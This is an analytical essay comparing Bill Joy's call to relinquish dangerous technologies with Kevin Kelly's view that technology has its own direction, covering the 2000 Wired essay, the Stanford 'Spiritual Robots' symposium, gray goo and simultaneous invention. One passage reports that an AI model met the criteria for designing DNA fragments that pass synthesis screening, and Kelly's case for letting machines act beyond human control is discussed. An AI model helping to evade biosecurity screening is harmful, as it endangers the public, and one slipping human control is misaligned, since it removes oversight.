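# Bill Joy and Kevin Kelly on Technological Autonomy and Relinquishment

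## The two men, the Wired essay and the Stanford meeting

In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which he proposed that humanity give up certain technologies before they were fully invented. He called this relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Kevin Kelly, the magazine's executive editor until 1999, came to hold nearly the opposite view. He thinks that technology develops according to its own tendencies, that bans only postpone it, and that people do more good by steering each new technology as it arrives. Both men believe that technology can escape its makers' control, but they disagree about what people can do about it.

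### Joy and Kelly

Joy's essay got much of its attention because of who he was. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had developed an early version of the Unix operating system. He then helped found Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist in 2000, and contributed to the Java programming language. From 1997 he co-chaired the committee that advised President Clinton on information technology, as Casey Walker noted in her introduction to an interview with him. Warnings about unchecked progress were old, but Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay the day it went on sale, noted that they had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was an insider, and still a fairly cheerful one. That same month *Fortune* ran a cover article by him called "Digital Wonders". He told Markoff that the *Fortune* piece dealt with short-term issues in the computer industry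 and the *Wired* essay with long-term forces that would be harder to control.

Kelly's authority came from his work as an editor and writer. Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, told an audience at Stanford that he was "not a scientist or technologist" but mostly a social observer. He had edited the *Whole Earth Review*, a journal of unorthodox technical news, from 1984 to 1990, and had helped to start the WELL, one of the first online communities. He co-founded *Wired* in 1993. His book *Out of Control* (1994) studies systems that nobody directs from the centre, such as beehives, ecosystems and computer networks, and his later thinking about technology builds on it. Joy was also an outsider to genetics and nanotechnology.

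### The technologies as they looked in 2000

Joy grouped his dangerous technologies as genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, or GNR, and counted machine intelligence under robotics. They stood at very different stages.

Genetic engineering was the most advanced, and the Human Genome Project was months from announcing its first draft. Joy gave a short speech in October 1999, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), which he later expanded into the *Wired* essay. He expected that people would soon be able to manipulate their own genes to prevent and cure disease. The same skill might let someone design a disease, and Joy worried in particular about a "white plague", a name taken from a Frank Herbert novel for an engineered illness that kills selectively.

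Molecular nanotechnology was still mainly theoretical. K. Eric Drexler had proposed it to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described an "assembler", a machine the size of a large molecule. It would hold reactive molecules in position and bond them in a programmed order, and so could build almost any stable structure from the atoms up. No one had made one. A single assembler could not place enough atoms in a lifetime to make anything large enough to see, so Drexler proposed that assemblers first build more assemblers. Joy thought that if this worked, the cost of physical goods might fall as the cost of transistors had over thirty years.

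Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and a great enthusiast for robots, reviewed the field in a talk at Stanford in April 2000, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. In 1979 a robot called the Stanford cart had taken about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. By 2000 research robots could travel down hallways for about a day before they got lost or stuck. Their computers ran a billion instructions per second, which Moravec estimated was equal to the brain of a guppy. He predicted a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010, then general-purpose robots at the level of a lizard, then of a mouse, and machines that could reason within thirty or forty years. Joy forecast that by 2029 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 1999, based on power doubling every eighteen months.

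For Joy, the three technologies are linked by self-replication, the ability of an organism, machine or program to make copies of itself that can make further copies. Suppose a nanomachine takes a thousand seconds, about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself (the figure is Drexler's). After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ machines, so ten rounds give 1,024 and thirty-six rounds, which take ten hours, give about 69 billion. If each machine consists of a billion carbon atoms, together they weigh little more than a milligram. Nine hours later the machines weigh nearly six tonnes. After 105 rounds, some twenty-nine hours from the start, they outweigh all the carbon in living things on Earth, which is roughly 550 billion tonnes. In the same time, an ordinary factory that turned out one machine every thousand seconds would make 105 machines.

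Gray goo is Drexler's name for the outcome in which self-replicating nanomachines multiply until they destroy the living world. The calculation behind it leaves out the limits on real populations. Gut bacteria in a rich broth double about every twenty minutes, but they have not covered the planet because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Gray goo would therefore require a replicator that can feed on ordinary living matter and has no effective enemies. Whether chemistry allows such a replicator was an open question in 2000. Joy argued that a single one would be enough for an accident.

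### How the essay came about, and what people made of it

In the essay, Joy traced his unease to a chance meeting in 1998. He and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, had both spoken at a technology conference, and they talked in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that people would soon merge with robots, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such predictions before and considered them science fiction, but he took this one seriously because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

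Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included a passage about a society that gradually becomes so dependent on its machines that it can no longer turn them off. The passage troubled Joy, and he then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose letter bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but admitted, in a sentence that Markoff picked out, "I saw some merit in the reasoning." He then read *Robot*, in which Moravec, a leading roboticist, calmly expected machines to succeed the human species.

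The first public result was Joy's speech to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. He was already worried that small groups would be able to use the new technologies without the big plants that nuclear weapons required. He ended by asking for a discussion of "what we want to become", and called for relinquishment only in the longer version in *Wired*.

His peers were split from the start. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, usually arguing that the next generation was really different. Danny Hillis, founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, was more sympathetic and said that very few technologists stepped back to look at the whole picture.

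*Wired*'s readers seem to have liked the essay. Its July issue gave about ten pages to 85 responses, according to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts. The writer had hoped to see Joy harshly criticised and reported with disappointment that most of the letters were generally favourable. This description is probably fair, since the writer wanted the opposite, but the letters a magazine chooses to print are a poor guide to what its readers think.

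The longer replies were mostly hostile. Max More, a philosopher who argued for using technology to overcome human limits, attacked Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) for ignoring earlier work on the subject and for unrealistic ideas about relinquishment. Michael Dertouzos, head of MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) that it was arrogant to suppose human logic could foresee the effects of research at all. John Seely Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s futurists promised a nuclear reactor in every home while pessimists waited for the apocalypse. The comparison counts equally against Joy's forecasts and Kurzweil's, on which Joy had relied. Kurzweil replied in October with *Promise + Peril* (2000), which held that the technologies were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of a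 halt.

### The Stanford symposium

Nearly three weeks after the essay went on sale, Joy had to defend it in person. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised a free public symposium at Stanford for the afternoon of Saturday 1 April 2000, called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The books by Kurzweil and Moravec had prompted both the symposium and a conference the year before at Indiana University, where Hofstadter taught, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded the official announcement to a mailing list. It listed four primary speakers: Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy, and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Kelly was one of four further panel members, along with Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist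 and nanotechnologist; Frank Drake, the astronomer who led the search for extraterrestrial intelligence; and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming. In a covering note, the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, warned that in view of Joy's recent essay "things may get a bit heated".

The fullest account of the day is an eyewitness report written that week, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). It estimates the overflow crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter told the audience frankly that he had stacked the panel with people who already accepted that a machine might have a mind, so that they would not spend the afternoon debating whether it could. This left nobody to make the objection Searle had raised in the hotel bar. It also left Joy nearly alone on the question of stopping. Koza gave him some support, while Merkle and Moravec opposed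 him, backed by Kurzweil. Holland and Koza put more effort into a separate dispute over whether machine intelligence was anywhere near as close as Kurzweil and Moravec supposed.

Moravec replied immediately that dynamite was also within anyone's reach, and that societies had developed defences against it much as organisms develop immune systems. If someone released an engineered disease, he said, there might be "considerable damage", but a thousand times as many people would work on a cure as had made the disease. Joy feared the new technologies because they need no rare materials and can be developed on a small scale. Moravec said that for the same reasons, the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". This is a serious objection to relinquishment, but it gives no reason to worry less about the danger.

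The sharpest exchanges were between Joy and Merkle, who were sitting side by side. As the eyewitness paraphrased him, Merkle argued that the world is tough and one must get to nanotechnology first, because otherwise someone with a worse outlook will. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was "mainly offensive or defensive", and by this account Merkle answered evasively. The answer mattered because the case for haste depends on whoever gets there first being able to protect everybody else. If nanotechnology favours the attacker, being first gives little protection, while each advance spreads the means of attack.

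Merkle proposed a specific safeguard against runaway replication, which he called the broadcast architecture. Nanomachines built this way would not carry complete instructions. They would wait for signals from outside and stop copying themselves if the signals stopped. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it does much less to stop someone who wants a runaway replicator and can put the instructions back in.

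Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all software and hardware development because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed, including the eyewitness, but Joy was visibly hurt. Within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that unbridled development of absolutely everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise. Both the joke and the concession come from this one eyewitness report, whose author plainly liked Joy, but the concession is consistent with Kurzweil's call for oversight in print that October.

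Joy does not seem to have won over the audience. Jones (2000), in *Re: Event on April 1*, thought Joy had done "an admirable job" before "a hostile audience" and had argued better than in *Wired*, but that Merkle had won. Afterwards people crowded around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour.

### The record of an exchange between Joy and Kelly

Kelly addressed Joy directly that afternoon. In a thirteen-minute talk, he took up "the issues that Bill has raised" about self-replicating things that escape control, and replied that people should expect to let such creations go. He ended by answering the symposium's question with "no way". No record has turned up of any reply from Joy. The eyewitness admired Kelly most of all the speakers but apologised for not being able to give specifics, and described Joy arguing only with Merkle and Kurzweil. Another audience member, Clements (2000), in *Re: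 Hofstadter Symposium*, came away with the question "What does technology want to do?" and contrasted it with Joy's wish to make technology stop. The question was Kelly's, though Clements did not mention him, so at least one listener heard the two positions as opposed.

Transcripts of individual talks are easy to find, but none has been found of the panel discussion, where Joy would most likely have answered. A recording may contain more. Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, told a scholars' mailing list in June that the panel discussions would follow the talks in a webcast and that Stanford's television channel was selling tapes. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* also pointed readers to the webcast.

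Joy and Kelly do not appear to have discussed the matter in public again. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes another meeting in 2000 where Joy appeared alongside Moravec, but only as a taped interview that the audience could question by typing. Joy's filmed discussion in the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (December 2001) was with Kurzweil. Readers have to reconstruct the argument between Joy and Kelly from what each wrote separately, chiefly Joy's essay and Kelly's 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. Joy wrote without Kelly's full case in front of him, and Kelly had ten years to see how Joy's forecasts were faring before his book appeared.

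## Joy's argument for giving up dangerous technologies

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, mixed memoir with warning and never set out his case as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack can grow with no further effort from anyone.
2. These technologies need knowledge more than rare materials or large plants, so small groups and even individuals can misuse them.
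3. Companies develop them for profit and in competition, with no common plan and no brakes.
4. People cannot escape the danger by moving into space, and defensive shields would either fail or be as dangerous as the things they kept out.
5. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic course.

### Replication, commerce and the ways out

Joy had spent much of 25 years working on computer networks, where replicating messages can get out of control but at worst disable a machine or network. He thought replication in living cells or nanomachines could do great physical damage. He also suspected that replication might be easier to achieve than people assumed, and cited a 1996 report of a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that helps to make copies of itself. That peptide only joined two ready-made halves, which is much simpler than building copies from whatever materials are available. In 2026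 the premise of self-replication holds for software and for genetics, because engineered viruses and bacteria inherit the ability to reproduce, but no robot or nanomachine can yet build another from raw materials.

Joy contrasted the weapons of the twentieth century, which governments had mostly developed in their own laboratories, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), which companies were developing quickly. By 2000 the US Department of Agriculture had already approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release. Joy used the atomic bomb as his example of a project that nobody stopped. The physicists at Los Alamos had started work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some of them asked whether to stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, argued for continuing so that the future United Nations would know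 about atomic weapons. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was close.

If a single government's project continued after its original purpose had gone, competing firms seeking profit will be even harder to stop. That difficulty is also a problem for relinquishment. Virginia Postrel, in Reason's *Joy, to the World*, argued that a ban would have to overcome people's wish to cure diseases and escape poverty as well as the technologies' value as weapons. She expected China and India to invest heavily in nanotechnology for its promise of plenty alone.

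Joy briefly addressed alternatives to relinquishment. Some people had proposed colonising the galaxy with self-copying probes. He answered that most of humanity would stay behind, and that those who left would probably take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would protect the living world as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living world itself, as an immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease.

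He then extended this objection to genetics and robotics in a couple of sentences, with no examples. This is the weakest part of his argument. Vaccines and disease surveillance are shields against engineered diseases, and they do not threaten the biosphere. Postrel pointed out that the United States gave up biological weapons but kept its Centers for Disease Control and went on vaccinating its troops. An imperfect defence can still save many lives, even if Joy is right that attack is easier than defence.

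The failure of escape and shields is also not enough to show that dangerous technologies must be given up, because governments could regulate them instead. Joy mentioned regulation as an alternative only in a footnote. He cited David Forrest's argument that legal liability would not work, because no nanotechnology developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere, and that only government regulation would remain. Joy called this "not a comforting thought" and did not discuss it further.

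### Whether knowledge alone is enough

Joy called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", meaning mass harm that requires know-how but no rare materials or large facilities. Nuclear weapons had required materials that were almost impossible to get, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy wrote of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them."

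*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this for genetics. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

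The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. AI did seem to help with the intermediate stages. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

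The overall failure rate matters more for Joy's premise than the comparison between the groups. All 153 people had access to the written knowledge and a laboratory, and 144 of them did not complete the core tasks. Some of the skills they lacked are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a culture sterile or seeing whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

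Still, nine beginners succeeded, and Joy's argument does not require most people to be dangerous, because one person is enough to make a contagious disease. But the nine are limited evidence for his argument, because they had a laboratory and materials that someone else had paid for, they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and their virus could not spread by itself.

AI models have improved since that summer, and they help more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now assumes that its best models could help beginners with weapons too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model on 22 September, the company treats the model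 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a similar model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gives the definition behind this judgement. A model reaches the level for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model reaches this level, and calls its classification of earlier models conservative. That classification is therefore a precaution and does not conflict with the trial's result for older models. Anthropic also says the work takes skill as well as knowledge. Its testers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave doses and yields that were really guesses, and that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors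 more often.

People who already have training look like the more immediate danger. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Joy's own examples fit this better than his claim about knowledge alone. The man who releases the disease in *The White Plague* is a molecular biologist, and Joy thought people were lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician instead. Joy's claim is much more plausible if "knowledge" includes laboratory training, but then it applies to far fewer people.

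### The forecasts of 2000

Joy forecast that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which requires power to double twenty times in thirty years. A fast personal computer of 2000 could do at most about four billion calculations a second. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, can do about 4.5 quadrillion on eight-bit numbers, roughly a million times as many. The best graphics cards for home computers can do about 100 trillion at ordinary precision. That is 25,000 times as many as the computer of 2000, whereas Joy's rate would have given about 165,000 times as many by 2026. The forecast has therefore come true early for specialised AI chips but is behind schedule for home computers. Joy expected the gains to come from replacing silicon transistors with single molecules, but chips still use silicon.

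He also thought this much computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that it would then be a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. The closest thing to this in 2026 is AI that helps develop its successors. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its researchers, and that AI had not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of its work.

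Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". For most of the 1990s he had doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon, but he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical. Gray goo now looks like the least urgent of his warnings. The twenty years ended in 2020, and as of 2026 no one has built an assembler. Molecular electronics also did not become the hugely profitable industry he expected by 2010.

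Joy took the figure of at least 30 percent for the risk of human extinction from the philosopher John Leslie, but did not mention that it covered the next five centuries. Spread evenly, that is about 7 percent per century, which gives humanity a 98 percent chance of surviving from 2000 to 2026. Its survival so far is therefore almost no evidence for or against Leslie's estimate, which was based on judgement rather than measurement. Joy added in a footnote that Leslie would put the risk substantially higher if one accepts the doomsday argument, which holds that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very earliest humans who will ever live, and so should expect fewer to come after them. Joy later became less gloomy, telling Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that he did not believe humans would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

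### What relinquishment would involve

Relinquishment goes further than a ban on weapons because it would limit the pursuit of knowledge itself, including research done before anyone has built anything. It is also selective. Joy thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he didn't list what to give up. He wrote that people might understand what to relinquish if they could agree, "as a species", on what they wanted and where they were going. Postrel replied that six billion people with their own plans will never agree on that. She is surely right, but governments have signed arms treaties without such agreement.

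Joy wanted to enforce relinquishment with a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks on computer networks as well as physical sites. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Verification would depend on transparency, because inspectors have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. This was fairly easy with nuclear weapons, since tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory designing a vaccine may look much like one designing a disease.

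Scientists and engineers would also adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and would have to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them personally. Joy saw this as answering a call by Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

Joy admitted that under his proposal people would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and companies would have to expose trade secrets. He suggested new kinds of intellectual property protection to make that acceptable, but still expected strong resistance. Postrel thought he had badly underestimated the losses. In her view, his system would need constant surveillance of every garage, basement and mountain hideaway on the planet.

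Her objection is strongest if knowledge alone is enough to make a weapon, since inspectors would then have only people to watch. The laboratory trial suggests that inspection would be easier in biology, where a weapon-maker also needs equipment, materials and practice. Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, already screen for dangerous sequences. This screening is imperfect. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that would pass it and still assemble into a virus, and the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Still, the laboratory trial makes the danger Joy described look smaller and his remedy look more practical.

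### Robots as successors or as children

Joy also feared that robots might replace humanity without anyone misusing them. He relied on Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, which was once an island. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly more effective bodies and nervous systems came from the north, and Moravec wrote that they wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that robot industries would do the same to people in a completely free market, competing with one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

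In his Stanford talk, Kelly argued that new species very rarely replace old ones. He said most find room between existing species and build on their success, which is why there are some two million species. He attributed most extinctions to other causes, such as climate change and comets. He thought people were far more likely to redefine themselves than to disappear.

Kelly's point shows that a species chosen at random will probably not lose its place to a newcomer. Moravec was describing a special case, in which the newcomer is better at getting the same scarce resources. Robots would need energy, land and materials, as people do. Humans have driven many species to extinction by using the land those species lived on, without taking over their way of life. So the rarity of replacement is little comfort if robots ever compete with people on equal terms.

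Moravec's marsupial example supports a warning about unregulated competition, but it does not show that robots will succeed us. South America still has around a hundred species of opossum, and fossils suggest that its large marsupial-like predators died out before similar placental ones arrived. Moravec also accepted that real markets are not fully free, and that governments could tax the robot industries and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

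Kelly also argued that if humans were replaced by 2100, civilised humans would have had the shortest lifespan of any species, since he counted 400 generations since the first cities and only four more until 2100. But civilised humans are not a separate species, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 12,000 of Kelly's 25-year generations. Even if our species were young, that would not protect it from a new danger.

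The two men also disagreed about whether robots could be our children. Joy wrote that robots would "in no sense be our children", but he was talking about people who download their minds into machines, and he doubted that the result would still be human. Kelly took the opposite phrase from Moravec and used it to describe what makers owe to what they make. He said that parents train their children and then let them go, and that never letting go would be cruel. People should likewise give robots good values, he said, so that the robots can make responsible decisions on their own. He also thought that a technology's power was proportional to how far it was out of control, and that a technology nobody worried about was not revolutionary enough.

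These claims do not directly contradict each other. A machine could fail to preserve the person whose mind went into it, and its makers could still have a duty to train it. Kelly's comparison supports that duty and supports giving up control gradually, but it does not show that the training will work. Human children share their parents' biology, grow up slowly among people of similar strength, and cannot copy themselves. Kelly himself weakened the comparison when he told the same audience that AIs would be closer to "artificial aliens" than to artificial humans. If he is right, experience with teenagers is a poor guide to training AIs.

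### Joy's later position

Joy campaigned hard for some months. In October, Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy was still producing at least one article or talk a week on the subject, but had few practical suggestions beyond relinquishment. Joy signed a book contract and moved into a New York hotel room full of works on plague and nuclear explosions. He was there on 11 September 2001. He eventually abandoned the book because thousands of people were by then writing about such threats.

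Joy (2006) said in *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, a TED talk that February, that he no longer really talked about the subject. He had by then joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which had just raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, including new vaccines, antiviral drugs and rapid tests. These were defensive shields of the kind he had dismissed in 2000. He still believed that attackers had the advantage, and told the audience that more technology could not solve the larger problem.

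Part of the idea of relinquishment appears in the talk and in the interview with Huang that June, though the word does not. Joy now wanted to limit access to certain information, above all the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which scientists were publishing on the internet. He and Kurzweil had written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. This proposal is narrower than the one in *Wired*, because scientists could go on acquiring the knowledge as long as they did not give it to everyone. Joy told Huang that such limits could greatly reduce the risk while preserving most of the ability to innovate.

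Joy also told the TED audience that "we can't pick the future, but we can steer the future", which is close to Kelly's view. To steer it, Joy proposed that companies insure against the catastrophes their products might cause, instead of seeking approval from regulators. Actuaries would set the price, and he expected companies to withdraw the most dangerous products because they would cost too much to insure. No insurer could cover the loss from a technology that could destroy the biosphere, so the market would in effect ban it. This would work only if every developer had to buy the insurance, which raises the problem of enforcement again.

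## Kelly's argument that technology has its own direction

In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) argued that people had never fully controlled technology, whereas Joy thought they were losing control of it. Kelly used the term "technium" for the whole of technology, culture and institutions, which he treated as one interconnected, self-reinforcing system. It includes machines, software, art, philosophical ideas and law, so the patent system that gives inventors rights over single technologies is also part of it.

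Kelly makes three claims about the technium that are easy to confuse. He says technology forms one system that sustains itself, that this system has tendencies or "wants" although it has no conscious will, and that its main inventions were bound to appear. Someone could accept any of these and reject the others. For example, the world economy is also one interdependent system, but it doesn't follow that every product in it had to exist.

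### A system with wants

There is strong evidence that technologies depend on one another. People need saws to cut hammer handles and hammers to beat out saw blades. In a talk on the day the book came out, published as Kelly and Myers (2010), *What Technology Wants*, Kelly held up his mobile phone and said it needed about a thousand other technologies to exist.

Kelly suggests calling an entity autonomous if it shows any of five traits: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance (getting energy and disposing of waste), control of its own goals, and self-improvement. He admits that no system in the technium shows them all. Drones can steer themselves but not repair themselves. Communication networks repair themselves but do not reproduce, and computer viruses reproduce but do not improve. He regards autonomy as a matter of degree, and in his launch talk he said the technium had only a "slight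 bit" of it.

Requiring only one trait out of five makes Kelly's test for autonomy too easy to pass. A candle flame would count as self-maintaining, because it draws in its own fuel and air and carries off its waste. Control of goals matters most for Joy's fears, and Kelly's best example of it is weak. He describes PR2, a research robot that finds wall sockets and plugs itself in, going around anyone who stands in its way. But its programmers told it to look for power. One early version kept plugging itself in when its batteries were full. Kelly counts this as an unexpected want, but an engineer would probably call it a bug.

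Kelly's evidence from computer networks is weaker still. He says that researchers cannot explain a few percent of the bits that change in transit, and concludes that "the technium is whispering to itself". But this shows only that nobody has found the cause of those errors. He also writes that the global network contains 170 quadrillion chips, and about as many transistors as a brain has neurons. These figures cannot both be right, because a brain has about 86 billion neurons, while 170 quadrillion chips would be some 25 million for every person alive in 2010.

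Kelly uses "wants" to mean that the technium has tendencies, and he compares it to a plant that leans towards the light without knowing it. It is hard to tell whether these tendencies belong to technology or to the people who make and buy it. Chips, for example, get smaller partly because customers pay for faster computers. Kelly's main reason for thinking that technology contributes something of its own is that different people keep coming up with the same inventions.

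### Simultaneous invention

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. Kelly collects dozens of such coincidences, along with several attempts to count them. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled 1,546 cases from before 1900. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had anticipated their work, and 62 percent said this had happened at least once. The economist Adam Jaffe studied patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions and found that in 45 percent of them the two sides had working models within six months of each other. Jaffe's figure is weak evidence of how common such coincidences are, because these disputes arise only when two people have invented much the same thing. Hagstrom's survey is better evidence, though it relies on the scientists' own judgement.

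The light bulb is Kelly's fullest example. Three historians, Robert Friedel, Paul Israel and Bernard Finn, list 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. The inventors' bulbs differed in the shape of the filament, the material of the wires, the strength of the current and the base, but all gave light by the same general method. Kelly thinks the method was inevitable but the details were not.

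Danny Hillis, the computer designer who had shown some sympathy for Joy in 2000, described to Kelly how fewer people remain at each stage of developing such an idea. Perhaps 10,000 people think of using electricity for lighting. A thousand of them imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a hundred work out details such as the metal and the vacuum pump, ten build a lamp that works reliably, and one gets the world to adopt it. Kelly concludes that somebody was certain to succeed, but that the chance of it being Edison was one in 10,000. The numbers are illustrative, and the certainty comes from choosing an invention that succeeded.

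These cases show convincingly that individual inventors are replaceable. If Edison had died young, people would still have had electric light. But the inventors had read much the same science, could buy much the same glass and pumps, and hoped to sell to the same customers. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection, had both read the same book by Thomas Malthus. The coincidences therefore show what happens when many people have the same knowledge and the same reasons to use it, but not what would happen if a society took away funding or permission. Kelly accepts part of this. He quotes the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who held that culture determines inventions, and says that an invention comes only when the earlier ones it needs are in place.

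Simonton's numbers are also consistent with some inventions never being made. He found that the cases fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. If an average of *m* people successfully invent each idea within reach, the share of ideas that exactly *k* people find is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. With an average of one, about 368 of every 1,000 ideas are found by one person, 184 by two and 80 by three or more. The other 368 are found by nobody, so no catalogue of discoveries can include them. This undiscovered share shrinks as more people try, which supports Kelly. If the average rises to five, only about seven ideas in 1,000 remain undiscovered. The pattern is good evidence that people will find most ideas within reach sooner or later, as long as they keep looking.

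The Second World War provided a stricter test, because secrecy kept the teams working on nuclear energy apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction. They all started from the same published physics. Four of the teams treated the formula as mere theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built a bomb. This is a difficulty for Joy, who wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself, because in this case the knowledge was much harder to contain than the weapon.

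### Inventions on separate continents

Peoples who had no contact are a better test, since they could not share recent knowledge. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo both invented the blowgun. Both used poisoned darts with a fibrous plug and held the pipe with two hands near the mouth while moving the far end in small circles. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric inventions that appeared separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the inventions appeared in each region. On a scale where 1 would mean an identical order, the first three regions scored 0.93, and the score was 0.85 with the Americas included.

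Those are high scores, but Troeng's list contains only inventions that several regions shared, so it leaves out those that only one region produced. The regions were also not fully independent. By Kelly's own dates, people crossed into America between 20,000 and 10,000 BCE, and they brought their skills with them. Some of the order is unavoidable too, since nobody can weave before they have thread. Kelly agrees, but says there is no obvious reason for other regularities, such as metalwork always following pottery. Metalwork did not always come second, though, since people around the Great Lakes of North America were hammering copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots.

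The historian David Nye, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2011), asked why the Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas never developed the wheel. Some people in ancient Mexico did put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there built carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them. So people can invent something and still find little use for it.

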